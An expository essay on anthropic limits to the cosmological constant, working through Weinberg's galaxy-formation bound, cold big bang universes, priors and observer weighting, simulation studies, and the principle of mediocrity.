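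Galaxies formed where denser regions of the early universe stopped expanding and collapsed under their own gravity. Λ made almost no difference at first, because matter was so dense. But expansion thins out matter and leaves the vacuum density unchanged, so the vacuum eventually dominates and clumps stop growing. Galaxies can never form if no region has collapsed by then.

*On Anthropic Solutions of the Cosmological Constant Problem* notes that one galaxy is enough to provide stars and planets, and that the accelerating expansion outside a galaxy hardly affects what happens inside it once it has formed. The limit therefore concerns only the formation of galaxies. Vilenkin explains that stars alone would not do as a proxy, because exploding stars scatter the heavy elements that planets need, and only a fairly massive object has enough gravity to hold on to them.

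### The condition for collapse

Weinberg modelled a dense region as a ball of matter without pressure. Let ρ be the average density of matter at some early time, and let δ be the fraction by which the ball is denser than average, so that δ = 0.005 means half a per cent. Let s be the ball's radius divided by its radius at that early time. Its expansion then obeys

(ds/dt)² = (8πG/3)(ρ/s + ρ_V s² − κ).

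The constant κ measures how tightly gravity binds the ball, and is zero for a ball of average density. (The first term should strictly contain the ball's own density, but δ is so small that ρ will do.)

The ball stops expanding when the bracket reaches zero, which means that ρ/s + ρ_V s² has to fall as low as κ. As the ball grows, this sum first falls and then rises again. It is smallest when

s³ = ρ/2ρ_V,

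which is the moment when the density of matter in the ball, ρ/s³, has dropped to 2ρ_V. The 2 appears because pressure also gravitates in general relativity. The vacuum has a negative pressure, which makes its repulsion twice as strong as its density alone would suggest. If the ball is still expanding at that moment, it will expand for ever.

At its smallest the sum equals 3(ρ²ρ_V/4)^(1/3), so the ball collapses only if κ is at least that large. Cubing both sides gives

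κ³ ≥ (27/4)ρ²ρ_V.

It remains to express κ in terms of δ. At early times ρ_V is negligible, and the time the ball takes to reach size s is proportional to s^(3/2)(1 + 3κs/10ρ). The ball is as old as its surroundings, for which κ is zero, so it must be smaller than an equal mass of average matter by a fraction κ/5ρ. Density varies as the inverse cube of size, which makes the ball denser by three times that fraction:

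δ = 3κ/5ρ, or κ = (5/3)ρδ.

Putting this into the condition for collapse gives (125/27)ρ³δ³ ≥ (27/4)ρ²ρ_V, and therefore

ρ_V ≤ (500/729)ρδ³.

This agrees with the published versions. Weinberg (1996), in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, uses the excess density, Δρ = ρδ, and writes the limit as 500(Δρ)³/729ρ². Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, solve for δ instead and require δ ≥ (729ρ_V/500ρ)^(1/3). They add that the ball need not be uniform, because only its average density matters. *Testing Lambda CDM cosmology at turnaround* (2014) similarly derives a minimum density excess from a minimum κ.

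The cube of δ makes the limit very sensitive to how uneven the early universe was. A convenient early time is recombination, when the first atoms formed and matter was about 1.3 billion times denser than it is today. The formula then gives these limits:

| Density excess at recombination | Largest ρ_V that allows collapse |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9ρ₀ |
| 0.5% | 110ρ₀ |
| 1% | 920ρ₀ |
| 5% | 110,000ρ₀ |

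With the observed vacuum density of 2.3ρ₀, a region could collapse only if it was at least 0.14 per cent denser than average at recombination.

### From distant galaxies to a number

Calculating a limit on Λ from this condition requires knowing how dense the densest relevant regions were. Weinberg avoided the question by using objects that astronomers had already seen. If light from a distant galaxy has a redshift z, the universe has expanded by a factor of 1 + z since the light set out, so matter was (1 + z)³ times denser at that time than it is now.

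A quick version of the argument uses galaxies that had formed by redshift 4, when the density of matter was 5³ = 125 times its present value, ρ₀. A vacuum density much smaller than 125ρ₀ would have been unimportant then, so it could not have prevented those galaxies from forming.

The condition for collapse improves on this estimate. If ρ_V is negligible, a ball with density excess δ finishes collapsing when the average density of matter outside has fallen to 500ρδ³/243π². The largest ρ_V that would still let the same ball collapse is 500ρδ³/729, which is greater by a factor of π²/3, or about 3.3. In 1987 the most distant known objects had redshifts of about 4.5. The earlier estimate therefore gives a limit of 5.5³ρ₀, or about 170ρ₀, and multiplying by π²/3 gives about 550ρ₀, which Vilenkin rounds to 500ρ₀. By 2004 astronomers had reported galaxies at redshifts of up to about 10, which raised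 the limit to some 4,000ρ₀.

Weinberg called his figure of about 500ρ₀ "a lower bound on the anthropic upper bound", so quoting it as the vacuum density at which observers become impossible is a misreading. Galaxies at redshift 4.5 show that densities up to about this value would not have prevented them from forming, but other galaxies might still have formed at a higher density. Finding older galaxies can therefore raise the figure.

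The true upper limit may not be sharp. Martel and colleagues assume that density variations at recombination follow a bell curve, which never falls to zero. On that assumption, a large enough universe contains a few extremely dense regions, some of which collapse even if Λ is enormous. The permitted range therefore has a definite upper limit only if we decide how rare galaxies can be in a universe that still counts as hospitable. In the schema, this decision is part of the bridge from parameter values to habitability.

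Even with this vagueness, the range is tiny compared with naive estimates of the vacuum density. But the measured density, 2.3ρ₀, is less than half a per cent of the range's upper limit, 500ρ₀. Whether such a small value should surprise us depends on the probability distribution for Λ, and the calculation assumes nothing about that distribution.

### The limit on negative Λ

A negative Λ adds to the attraction of matter, so it does not stop galaxies from forming. The danger is that the whole universe collapses too soon. Weinberg gives the total lifetime of a spatially flat universe with a negative vacuum density as

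T = (2π/3)√(3/(8πG|ρ_V|)).

Making the vacuum density four times as negative therefore halves the lifetime.

Vilenkin assumes that life needs about as long to develop as our universe has existed, and concludes that ρ_V cannot be much below −ρ₀. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* attributes the same figure to Weinberg and combines it with the upper limit:

−1 < ρ_V/ρ₀ < 550.

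The lower limit of −ρ₀ looks stricter than necessary. With the measured density of matter, Weinberg's formula gives a universe at ρ_V = −ρ₀ a lifetime of about 53 billion years. Requiring a lifetime of only 14 billion years, close to the present age of our universe, would allow vacuum densities down to about −15ρ₀. The lower limit is reasonable as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but like the upper limit of 550ρ₀, it is not a precise boundary.

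The two ends of the range also use different proxies for observers. The proxy at the upper end is whether a galaxy forms, since observers need one and have no time limit once it exists. Galaxies are plentiful at the lower end, so the proxy there is whether observers have enough time to appear.

### What the calculation holds fixed

Koberinski and colleagues describe Weinberg as holding our knowledge of structure formation fixed. In particular, he kept the density variations at recombination as they are in our universe. If these variations were ten times stronger, δ would be ten times larger and the limit on ρ_V would rise a thousandfold.

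Weinberg kept the other quantities the same because the permitted values of Λ are so close together, by the standards of particle physics, that moving from one to another should hardly change anything else. Λ was also negligible before recombination, so it could not have affected the density variations at that time. This is a good answer to the worry that changing Λ would change other constants with it, but it does not cover constants that vary independently. Martel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if other constants do vary independently, their result applies only to universes in which those constants have the values we observe.

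Adams, Alexander and colleagues (2017) let several quantities vary together in *Constraints on Vacuum Energy from Structure Formation and Nucleosynthesis*. They describe the initial unevenness of a universe by an amplitude, Q, which is about 10⁻⁵ in ours. Clumps begin to grow substantially when matter outweighs radiation, and then grow roughly in proportion to the expansion until the vacuum energy dominates. For a clump to collapse before then, the vacuum density must be less than about Q³ times the density when this growth began.

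That starting density also depends on η, the number of protons and neutrons per photon. With more matter per photon, matter outweighs radiation earlier, when the universe is hotter and denser. The temperature at that moment is proportional to η, and the density is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. The limit on ρ_V therefore grows as Q³η⁴. When measured in Planck units, the limit also grows as the square of the strength of gravity, G.

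Adams and colleagues then ask how far each quantity could rise before something else went wrong:

| Quantity | Possible increase | What they require | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, Q | 1,000 times | Passing stars leave enough planets undisturbed | 10⁹ times higher |
| Matter per photon, η | At least 1,000 times | Some hydrogen survives to make water | 10¹² times higher |
| Strength of gravity, G | 200,000 times | Stars can burn steadily | 4 × 10¹⁰ times higher |

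If all of these parameters can vary, the limit on ρ_V is about 10⁻⁹⁰ in Planck units, some 30 orders of magnitude above the observed value. This is far below the naive estimate of about 1, so the existence of observers still rules out nearly all of the values that particle physics would suggest. But the permitted range is much too wide to pick out the observed value.

The result for hydrogen seems fairly secure. Adams and colleagues simulated the nuclear reactions in the universe's first few minutes and found that even a large increase in η turns only about 30 per cent of the matter into helium. The reactions stop once they have used up nearly all the neutrons, so most of the protons survive as hydrogen. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) gives the same factor of a trillion for η.

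The limit on Q is much more debatable. A larger Q makes galaxies form earlier and therefore denser, and in a dense galaxy passing stars pull planets out of their orbits. Max Tegmark and Martin Rees calculated in 1998 that this would disrupt most planetary orbits if Q were above about 10⁻⁴. Adams and colleagues allow values up to 10⁻² because their requirement is weaker. On what they call an optimistic view, about half the stars in a galaxy the size of the Milky Way could still have habitable planets. Aguirre, relying on Tegmark and Rees, describes a universe with a Q of 10⁻² as full of black holes and "rather inhospitable to life". *Naturalness* (2022) takes a middle position, that Q could rise by at least a factor of ten.

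This disagreement matters because the limit on Λ is proportional to the cube of Q. If Q can reach only 10⁻⁴, the limit rises by a factor of 1,000, but if Q can reach 10⁻², it rises by a factor of a billion. The permitted range for Λ therefore depends partly on how many undisturbed planets a universe needs, which a theory of gravity cannot determine.

### Aguirre's cold big bang

All these calculations start from the parameter values of our universe and try values progressively further from them, whereas Aguirre started with a value far from ours. Our universe contains about two billion photons for every proton or neutron, left over from a very hot beginning. He considered universes that begin with only about one photon for each, a "cold big bang", and asked whether they could produce a star like the Sun that contains some carbon, nitrogen and oxygen and burns for five billion years without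 anything disturbing its planets. He chose this demanding test because it favours his opponents, since assuming that all observers resemble us makes their permitted range as narrow as it can be.

Unlike our hot big bang, a cold one can produce plenty of heavy elements before any stars form. Aguirre's main example has one photon and about 2.5 leptons (electrons and neutrinos, less their antiparticles) for each proton or neutron. Its early nuclear reactions turn about 15 per cent of the matter into helium and make heavy elements in roughly the proportion found in the Sun. The first stars could therefore have rocky planets.

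Stars can also form much sooner. With so little radiation to slow this, matter starts to clump almost at once, and clumps of about 100 solar masses collapse first. If Q is 10⁻⁸, a thousand times smaller than ours, they collapse about 30 years after the big bang, whereas the first structures in our universe took at least 100 million years to form. Each clump should then break up into smaller pieces, some about as massive as the Sun.

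The young stars would be packed so tightly that, if they stayed together, close encounters would wreck planetary systems in far less than five billion years. Aguirre argues that such clusters don't last, because random encounters keep giving a few stars enough speed to escape. This happens faster than the much closer encounters that would disturb a planet. At Q = 10⁻⁸ at least some stars should escape in time, and at much lower values the whole cluster should disperse before planets are disturbed.

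Once the first stars exist, Λ can take over without harming them. The average density at that stage is about 10⁻¹² grams per cubic centimetre, so Λ could be about 17 orders of magnitude larger than the observed value. (That figure is for Q = 10⁻⁸. The limit again falls as the cube of Q, so at 10⁻⁹ the gap is 14 orders of magnitude.)

Aguirre does not claim to have proved that such universes are habitable. He is unsure whether the first clumps would break up into smaller stars, though he suggests that dark matter could produce stars of the right mass in another way. Nearby supernovae might destroy the discs of gas and dust from which planets form. The right mixture of particles may also be hard to get, because reactions in the very early universe tend to leave too many antineutrinos, which would fill the universe with neutrons and turn most of its matter into heavy elements. He lists several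 speculative ways around this. His best defence is that we probably couldn't make a much stronger case for sun-like stars in a *hot* big bang if we had never seen a star. That seems fair, and the same difficulty applies just as much to claims that a universe could not have observers.

### Several permitted regions

The cold universes are not just an extension of the region around our own parameters. Tegmark and Rees found that, with everything else fixed, Q has to lie between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Below that range, gas cannot cool well enough to form stars. Reducing the number of photons compensates for a smaller Q, but according to their calculation, if Q is too small, no number of photons both lets the gas cool and keeps the planets safe.

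Aguirre's universes lie well beyond that point. Their gas is dense and already contains heavy elements, so molecules and dust can cool it, and the clusters disperse before their stars do much damage. As Q and the number of photons fall together, universes seem to go from hospitable to barren and back to hospitable.

He also describes universes that start out cold but have stronger density variations. Their first objects are supermassive stars and black holes, whose radiation heats the surrounding gas until it has about as many photons as ours. Galaxies then form much later, in the familiar way. If we describe each universe by its starting values, there are at least three candidates for a permitted region:

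| Region | Photons per proton or neutron | Q | Origin of sun-like stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | About 10⁹ | About 10⁻⁵ | Galaxies, after earlier stars have made heavy elements |
| Δ′ | About 1 | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ | Small clumps, soon after the big bang |
| Δ″ | About 1 at first | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | Galaxies, after the first massive objects have heated the gas |

Because of regions like these, Koberinski and colleagues suggest replacing Δ in the schema's conclusion with Δ ∨ Δ′ ∨ Δ″. The new conclusion is weaker, just as "she is in Paris, Lima or Oslo" is weaker than "she is in Paris". There may be more regions, since nobody has searched the whole parameter space. Some of these regions may also join up if one varies a quantity that Aguirre kept fixed.

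Δ and Δ′ are separate only when the parameters are considered together. The values of Λ allowed in each overlap, because a small Λ is harmless in both, and together they form a single range with a much higher upper limit. A physicist who looked only at Λ would miss that this range comes from quite different kinds of universe.

Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, uses the cold big bang as an argument against anthropic explanations in general. Cold universes have plenty of stars and carbon chemistry, so the need for observers cannot explain why we do not live in one. Smolin is right about the permitted range, but a defender can reply that an ensemble might contain very few cold universes. Aguirre himself says that people committed to anthropic reasoning could use his models to learn what their ensemble must be like. The defender's reply depends on information about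 the ensemble that the schema doesn't supply.

### Carbon and the Higgs field

In particle physics it can be hard even to say what "keeping everything else the same" means, as with the production of carbon. Stars make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei, and the resonance that Hoyle predicted makes this process efficient. The rate falls exponentially as the energy of the resonance rises, so one might expect a small increase to eliminate carbon.

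*Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* explains why this is too simple. The reaction supplies the heat that supports the star against its own gravity. If the reaction slows, the star contracts and heats up until the reaction speeds up again. Carbon becomes scarcer mainly because the hotter star turns more of it into oxygen. Early simulations of stars showed no significant change when the energy rose by 60 keV (thousand electronvolts), and very little carbon when it rose by 277 keV. Later simulations showed only small changes when the energy shifted by up to 100 keV in either direction.

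To turn this into a limit on a fundamental parameter, physicists have to know how the resonance depends on that parameter. One such parameter is the strength of the Higgs field, which fills space and gives quarks and electrons their masses. Craig Hogan calculated in 2006 that carbon production sets an upper limit on this strength, about 5 per cent above the observed value. Tesla Jeltema and Marc Sher had found a lower limit in 2000, about 1 per cent below the observed value.

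Schellekens suggests that Hogan's result may conflict with Jeltema and Sher's because they treated nuclear forces differently or because they held different quantities fixed. Hogan fixed the energy scale of the strong force. Jeltema and Sher fixed the force's strength at extremely high energies, so changing the Higgs field also shifts the energy scale at which the force binds nuclei. Both could still say that they had changed only the Higgs field.

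Schellekens still thinks that changing the strength of the Higgs field by a few per cent in either direction, relative to the scale of the strong force, would have drastic consequences. This would be a very narrow range, since the field could conceivably be up to 10¹⁷ times stronger than it is. One objection is that the calculations concern carbon and oxygen rather than observers. Nobody knows what ratio of the two life requires, and more massive stars might supply whatever ordinary ones failed to make. Heavier elements would exist even without carbon, and Schellekens allows that they might support another kind of life.

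The permitted range of the electron's mass also depends on which form of hydrogen life needs. If electrons were 2.5 times heavier, ordinary hydrogen would be unstable, because its proton would capture its electron and become a neutron. But if life could use tritium, a form of hydrogen with two neutrons in its nucleus, electrons could be about 20 times heavier than they are.

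## What must be added before the range becomes a prediction?

Weinberg's limit allows a vacuum density of up to about 550ρ₀, and astronomers have measured 2.3ρ₀. People often call this a successful anthropic prediction of Λ. Whether it is one depends on which of at least three meanings of "prediction" in this debate they are using.

### Three meanings of "prediction"

A *restriction* is a range that follows from the premises, such as 40 to 60 for the reading on our dial. A *probability distribution* also gives the probability of each value within the range. Either one is a *forecast* if it is made before anyone has measured the value. Hoyle forecast a resonance in carbon without using an ensemble or a probability distribution.

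The schema only restricts the constants to a range. Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, writes that finding this range is "in no way a prediction". It shows how sensitive some process, such as the formation of galaxies, is to the constants. Weinberg published his limit on Λ before anyone had measured Λ, so it was also a forecast, but a weak one, because a vacuum density of zero, 2.3ρ₀ or 500ρ₀ would have satisfied it equally well.

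### The weighting formula

To get from the range to a probability distribution, physicists use the formula

P(observed A) ∝ P_prior(A) × N_obs(A).

A is a possible value of the parameter, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P_prior(A) is the prior distribution, which describes how common each value is across the ensemble before we take observers into account. It has to come from a theory of how the universes arise. N_obs(A) is the number of observers in a universe where the parameter has the value A, and it is zero outside the permitted range. Multiplying the two factors gives the relative number of observers who measure each value, and dividing by the total turns these numbers into probabilities.

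The dial shows how each factor matters. As before, observers arise only at the 21 settings from 40 to 60.

| Assumptions | Probability of each setting from 40 to 59 | Probability of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All settings are equally common and have equally many observers | 1/21 | 1/21 |
| Universes at 60 have ten times as many observers | 1/30 | 1/3 |
| Universes at 60 have ten times as many observers but are ten times rarer | 1/21 | 1/21 |

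The permitted range is the same in every row, so it cannot tell us which row is right.

The prior and N_obs must use the same unit. Aguirre, in *On making predictions in a multiverse*, points out that the prior can count universes, volumes of space, or protons and neutrons, and that these counts may differ enormously. Suppose that universes at 60 have ten times as many observers because they are ten times larger. If we count universes, the prior is equal for all settings and N_obs is ten times higher at 60. If we count volume, the prior is ten times higher at 60 and the number of observers per unit of volume is the same for all settings. Either way, the probability of 60 is one third. If we counted volume in the prior and then multiplied by observers per universe, we would get a wrong answer because we would include the factor of ten twice.

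A steep prior pushes the expected value towards an edge of the permitted range. If each setting of the dial is twice as common as the one below it, about half of all observers find their dial at 60 and another quarter find it at 59. Aguirre discusses this pattern as the "principle of living dangerously", and Carter's explanation of the weakness of gravity relied on it.

The formula describes what a randomly chosen observer would measure. It applies to us only if we also assume typicality, meaning that we are ordinary members of the group of observers it covers.

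### Weinberg's case for a flat prior

Nobody has derived the prior for Λ from an established theory. Weinberg argued that this hardly matters, because any reasonable prior should be almost flat across the permitted range, meaning that equal intervals of Λ are about equally probable.

His reason is that the permitted range is so narrow. In Planck units, the vacuum density might plausibly be anywhere up to about 1, while the permitted range is only about 10⁻¹¹⁸ wide. A smooth curve that changes substantially over a distance of 1 changes by only about one part in 10¹¹⁸ across the permitted range, so it is almost flat there.

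This would fail if the prior did something unusual close to zero, such as rising steeply. Martel and colleagues reply that nothing we know of in fundamental physics makes a vacuum density of zero special. The total comes from several unrelated contributions, which would have to cancel exactly to reach zero. They compare this with the temperature of Antarctic ice. The probability distribution for that temperature must fall to zero at absolute zero and at the melting point, because ice exists only between them, but it has no reason to do anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit, an arbitrary point on the scale.

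Uzan adds that many of the possible values must fall in the range. If a dial could stop only at multiples of 25, then 50 would be the only setting in the range, and a flat prior would be very misleading.

A flat prior does not make a small Λ likely. Suppose that every universe with a vacuum density between zero and 550ρ₀ had the same number of observers, and that universes above this limit had none. The chance of measuring 2.3ρ₀ or less would be 2.3/550, or about 0.4 per cent. Anyone who argues that our value is fairly ordinary must therefore show that observers become much scarcer well below the limit.

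### When the prior is not flat

Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, tested Weinberg's argument on specific models. In one group of models, what looks like a cosmological constant is really the energy V of a field, φ, that changes extremely slowly. Quantum fluctuations during inflation give φ different values in different places, and under a fairly mild condition all values of φ become equally common. The prior for the vacuum density is then

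P_prior(ρ_V) ∝ 1/V′(φ),

where V′ is the slope of V. Where the slope is gentle, many values of φ have almost the same energy, so that energy is common. The prior is flat only if the slope is constant.

In these models, the slope may not be nearly constant, even over such a tiny range of energies. The slope must be extraordinarily small, or φ would already have rolled downhill and its energy would not look constant. Even a tiny range of energy therefore corresponds to a huge range of φ, wider than the distance over which the slope of such an energy curve normally stays the same in particle physics. The range may therefore cover a large piece of the curve, whereas Weinberg's argument assumed a very small one.

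The result depends on the form of V:

| Energy of the field | Prior for a small vacuum density |
|---|---|
| A large constant, nearly cancelled by a term in φ² | Almost flat |
| A steady slope with sizeable ripples | Uneven |
| Proportional to φ², with no other vacuum energy | ∝ ρ_V^(−1/2) |
| Proportional to φ⁴, with no other vacuum energy | ∝ ρ_V^(−3/4) |

The last two models assume that some unknown mechanism has removed all other vacuum energy. This makes zero a special value, so we should not expect Weinberg's argument to apply to them. Garriga and Vilenkin call it "bad news" that the prior is not flat in general, because the prediction then depends on speculative details of the theory. But many forms of V do give a flat prior, and some of the others fit the measured Λ better than a flat prior does.

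In *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems*, Garriga and Vilenkin studied models in which Λ changes in steps as bubbles form. The prior can be flat if there is just one kind of flux, its steps are tiny, and bubbles form often enough to keep reshuffling the values of Λ. Otherwise, regions with a larger Λ come to occupy most of the volume because they expand faster, and the prior favours large values.

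Bousso and Polchinski's mechanism, with many kinds of flux, is more troublesome because vacua with nearly the same Λ can have completely different fluxes. In the earlier example with three fluxes, (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 4) both give λ = 0.12 but have no flux in common. Garriga and Vilenkin see no reason why such different vacua should be equally common. They also expect particle physics, and therefore the formation of galaxies and life, to differ between them, and they conclude that the anthropic approach to Λ does not work in this case. These differences might average out when there are enough vacua, but someone would have to show that they do. This result is awkward for defenders of the anthropic approach, since Bousso and Polchinski's mechanism is the usual reason for thinking that string theory provides enough values of Λ.

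### A distribution from the matter in galaxies

Martel and colleagues assumed a flat prior and calculated N_obs, the number of observers. Since Λ hardly affects a galaxy once it has formed, they took this number to be proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies.

Let δ_min = (729ρ_V/500ρ)^(1/3) be the smallest density excess that lets a region collapse, where ρ is again the average density of matter at an early time, and let σ be the width of the bell curve of density excesses. In the simplest version of Martel and colleagues' model, each dense region is isolated and can draw in matter from around it. The probability that a random observer measures a vacuum density greater than ρ_V is then

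P(>ρ_V) = exp(−δ_min²/2σ²).

When the vacuum density is so large that δ_min is several times σ, hardly any regions collapse, so very few observers measure such a density. Very small densities are also improbable because, although galaxies form easily there, few universes fall in such a narrow interval under a flat prior.

We can apply the formula to our own universe. When matter was a billion times denser than it is today, a region needed a density excess of about 0.0015 to collapse despite a vacuum density of 2.3ρ₀. Garriga and Vilenkin give σ as about 0.0033 for regions with roughly the mass of the bright inner part of a large galaxy. The chance of measuring 2.3ρ₀ or less is then

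1 − exp(−0.0015²/(2 × 0.0033²)) ≈ 10 per cent.

If observers need larger objects, σ drops to about 0.0024 and the chance rises to 18 per cent. The full model, in which neighbouring regions compete for matter, gives somewhat lower figures. Garriga and Vilenkin summarise the result as 5 to 10 per cent. They admit this is not very large, but call it "rather impressive" that it is not negligible, given how far the measured value is from what particle physics suggests.

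The distribution is also very broad. In the full model, 90 per cent of observers measure a value between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average, so the top of the range is almost 190 times the bottom. The median is about 1.5σ³ρ. For the two values of σ above, this is roughly 53ρ₀ and 21ρ₀, or 23 and 9 times the measured density.

The prediction also depends on how massive an object must be to hold on to the heavy elements that its first stars produce, which Martel and colleagues did not know. They considered masses from that of a globular cluster (a dense ball of perhaps a million stars) to that of a small group of galaxies. Density variations are stronger on smaller scales, so if small objects can support observers, the typical observer measures a larger Λ.

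### What physicists expected before 1998

Several physicists had published anthropic expectations for Λ before supernovae gave the first strong evidence for a positive value in 1998. Weinberg wrote in 1987 that if anthropic reasoning explained why Λ is small, the vacuum density should be about 10 to 100 times ρ₀. He assumed the density would lie near the largest value that allows any galaxies to form.

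In 1995 Vilenkin pointed out that most observers live where galaxies are plentiful, not where they are barely possible. According to Garriga and Vilenkin, he expected a density of no more than about 10ρ₀ and probably not far below that. In a preprint from January 1997, Martel and colleagues calculated the density we should find if our universe had the median value. For an expansion rate close to the one astronomers now measure, they got between 4ρ₀ and 6ρ₀, depending on the size of the objects that observers need. They warned that this prediction "carries low confidence", since we might easily not be near the median.

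The later expectations came within a factor of five of the measured 2.3ρ₀. This was a success, since many physicists at the time believed that Λ was exactly zero. But the forecast was not completely blind, because Martel and colleagues opened their paper by mentioning "persistent hints" that the vacuum density was positive and up to three times ρ₀.

Their figure of 4ρ₀ to 6ρ₀ differs from a median 9 to 23 times the measured density because they had to infer σ from the cosmic microwave background, and the result depends on the value of Λ in our universe. A smaller Λ implies stronger density variations, which raise the median. Λ turned out to be smaller than they had supposed, so the value expected for a typical observer went up.

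### Calculations based on stars

More recent calculations use stars instead of matter in galaxies. Sorini and colleagues compare their results with two earlier sets of computer simulations. In 2018, Barnes and colleagues reran a detailed simulation of galaxy formation with different values of Λ, and in one version they assumed that observers appear five billion years after their stars form. In 2022, Oh and colleagues followed star formation much further into the future. Sorini and colleagues used a simpler mathematical model instead of a simulation, which let them consider an unlimited future and far larger values of Λ.

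All four calculations in the table assume a flat prior and leave out negative values of Λ. The table gives the medians as multiples of the measured value.

| Calculation | Proxy for observers | Largest Λ considered | Time covered | Median Λ | Chance of a value as low as ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues | Matter in galaxies | No limit | Unlimited | 9 to 23 | 5 to 10% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Stars, after a delay | 300 times ours | 20.7 billion years | 59 | 1.9% |
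| Oh and colleagues | Stars | 100 times ours | 97 billion years | 8 | 12.9% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Stars | 100,000 times ours | Unlimited | 539 | 0.5% |

Sorini and colleagues' median is about 1,240ρ₀, more than twice Weinberg's 550ρ₀. The median can be higher because Weinberg's figure was only a lower bound on the true limit.

Their result may seem strange, because they also find that our Λ is close to the best value for making stars. About 23 per cent of the ordinary matter in our universe will eventually turn into stars. The highest share is about 27 per cent, at roughly a tenth of our Λ. As Λ increases above that value, the share declines slowly, falling below 5 per cent only when Λ is more than 100 times ours.

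This slow decline matters, as a rough calculation shows. Under a flat prior, universes with Λ between 1 and 100 times ours are 99 times as common as those with Λ between zero and ours. Even if only 5 per cent of their matter became stars, they would produce 99 × 5 = 495 units of stars, compared with at most 27 units from the universes with a smaller Λ. This limits the chance of a value as low as ours to about 5 per cent. Including values up to 100,000 times ours lowers it to 0.5 per cent. Few observers live in the universes that are best at making stars, because those universes are so rare in this ensemble.

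### Why the results differ

The calculations of Martel and colleagues and of Sorini and colleagues differ partly in which objects they count. A large Λ stops clumps from merging into big galaxies, but clumps that have already formed can go on making stars because their dense gas cools efficiently. In Sorini and colleagues' model, when Λ is 10,000 times ours, all stars form in clumps of 10⁸ to 10⁹ solar masses, at most a thousandth the mass of a galaxy like the Milky Way. A calculation that counts only matter in large galaxies treats such a universe as almost empty.

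It is unclear whether these small clumps could hold on to enough heavy elements to support observers. Sorini and colleagues count all stars equally and do not track heavy elements, so they may overestimate the number of observers in universes with a very large Λ.

The range of Λ probably explains much of the gap between Sorini and colleagues' 0.5 per cent and Barnes and colleagues' 1.9 per cent. In Sorini and colleagues' distribution, between 16 and 50 per cent of observers measure a Λ below 300 times ours. If we counted only these observers, the chance of a value as low as ours would rise to between 1 and 3 per cent. This could account for most of the gap if Barnes and colleagues' distribution stops at 300 times our value.

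The same adjustment cannot explain Oh and colleagues' result. Even if Sorini and colleagues had stopped at 100 times our Λ, the chance would have been at most a little over 3 per cent, far below 12.9 per cent. Star formation must therefore decline considerably faster with rising Λ in Oh and colleagues' simulations than in the 2024 model.

The studies also treat black holes differently. Energy from the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies can heat gas and prevent it from forming stars. Barnes and colleagues simulated this directly, whereas Sorini and colleagues did not, though they adjusted their model to match observed galaxies. Sorini and colleagues acknowledge that including it might reduce star formation at large Λ and make our value less unusual. But Oh and colleagues also left it out and still found a much higher chance, so this omission cannot be the only reason for the disagreement.

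Counting only stars formed before an early cut-off has less effect than one might expect. In the 2024 model, a universe with 100 times our Λ has made half its stars by an age of about 20 billion years. A cut-off near that age excludes the other half, but it also excludes many of the stars in universes like ours, where about 68 per cent of star formation is still to come.

How one weights the universes can matter more than any of this. The figure of 1.9 per cent comes from giving equal amounts of matter equal weight, whatever the value of Λ. Barnes and colleagues also tried two weightings that count only observers within a region of each universe limited by how far signals can travel. Such a region contains less matter when Λ is large. With one weighting, the median dropped to 0.34 times our value, and the chance of a value as low as ours rose to 86 per cent. With the other, the figures were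 0.65 times and 73 per cent. They used the same simulations each time, so the change comes entirely from the weighting.

### Other priors and other parameters

Sorini and colleagues also tried priors that favour small values of Λ:

| Prior | Median Λ, compared with ours | Chance of a value as low as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 539 | 0.5% |
| ∝ Λ^(−0.1) | 389 | 1.0% |
| ∝ Λ^(−0.75) | 2.8 | 39% |
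| ∝ Λ^(−0.9) | 0.18 | 65% |

A prior proportional to Λ^(−0.75) makes our value quite ordinary. It would be appropriate if the vacuum density were the fourth power of some energy and all values of that energy were equally common. Garriga and Vilenkin's model with a field energy proportional to φ⁴ leads to the same prior, for the same mathematical reason. But Sorini and colleagues warn against choosing a prior because it gives the desired answer, and they know of no compelling theoretical argument for this one. This prior also rules out negative values of Λ, which string theory readily produces.

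They conclude that either the anthropic approach is invalid or more parameters than Λ must vary across the ensemble. In their discussion they also allow that one of their assumptions, such as the flat prior or the model of star formation, may be wrong. Given how far the results in the two tables differ, this seems at least as likely as the other two possibilities. A 0.5 per cent chance counts against the combination of a flat prior, stars as the proxy and their model of star formation, but it does not show which of these to give up.

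Letting more parameters vary may not help. It can raise the upper limit on Λ by many orders of magnitude, which might make our small value even less typical. Aguirre reports that the anthropic explanation of Λ survives if neutrino masses also vary, but fails if the strength of the density variations, Q, varies too, unless the prior for Q strongly favours small values. Each extra parameter also needs its own prior, and Weinberg's argument for a flat prior depended on the permitted range of Λ being narrow. Most other parameters have a much wider permitted range relative to the values they might take.

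## Can the required probabilities be justified?

The weighting formula gives the share of observers who measure each value of a parameter. We can use it to predict what we will measure only if we are typical observers and physicists can count observers across the whole ensemble. Both requirements are controversial.

### The principle of mediocrity

In *The Principle of Mediocrity*, Vilenkin (2011) argues that the usual anthropic principle is of little use for testing a theory because it is bound to be true. He instead asks what a randomly picked observer in the multiverse would measure, and assumes that we are typical. To predict a parameter with 95 per cent confidence, he discards 2.5 per cent of the distribution at each end and expects our value to lie in the rest.

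He calls this assumption the principle of mediocrity. It can mislead, since some observers do live at the extremes. *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, an early statement of the principle, warns that its predictions "are not guaranteed to be correct".

Vilenkin defends the principle with a bet. The organisers of a meeting put a white or black hat on each guest and remove the mirrors. You see that 80 per cent of the people around you wear white hats, and you must bet £100 on the colour of your own. If the guests all assume that they are typical and bet on white, 80 per cent of them win. If they all toss a coin, only half win. Guests with more information should use it, so a woman who notices that most women are wearing black hats should bet on black.

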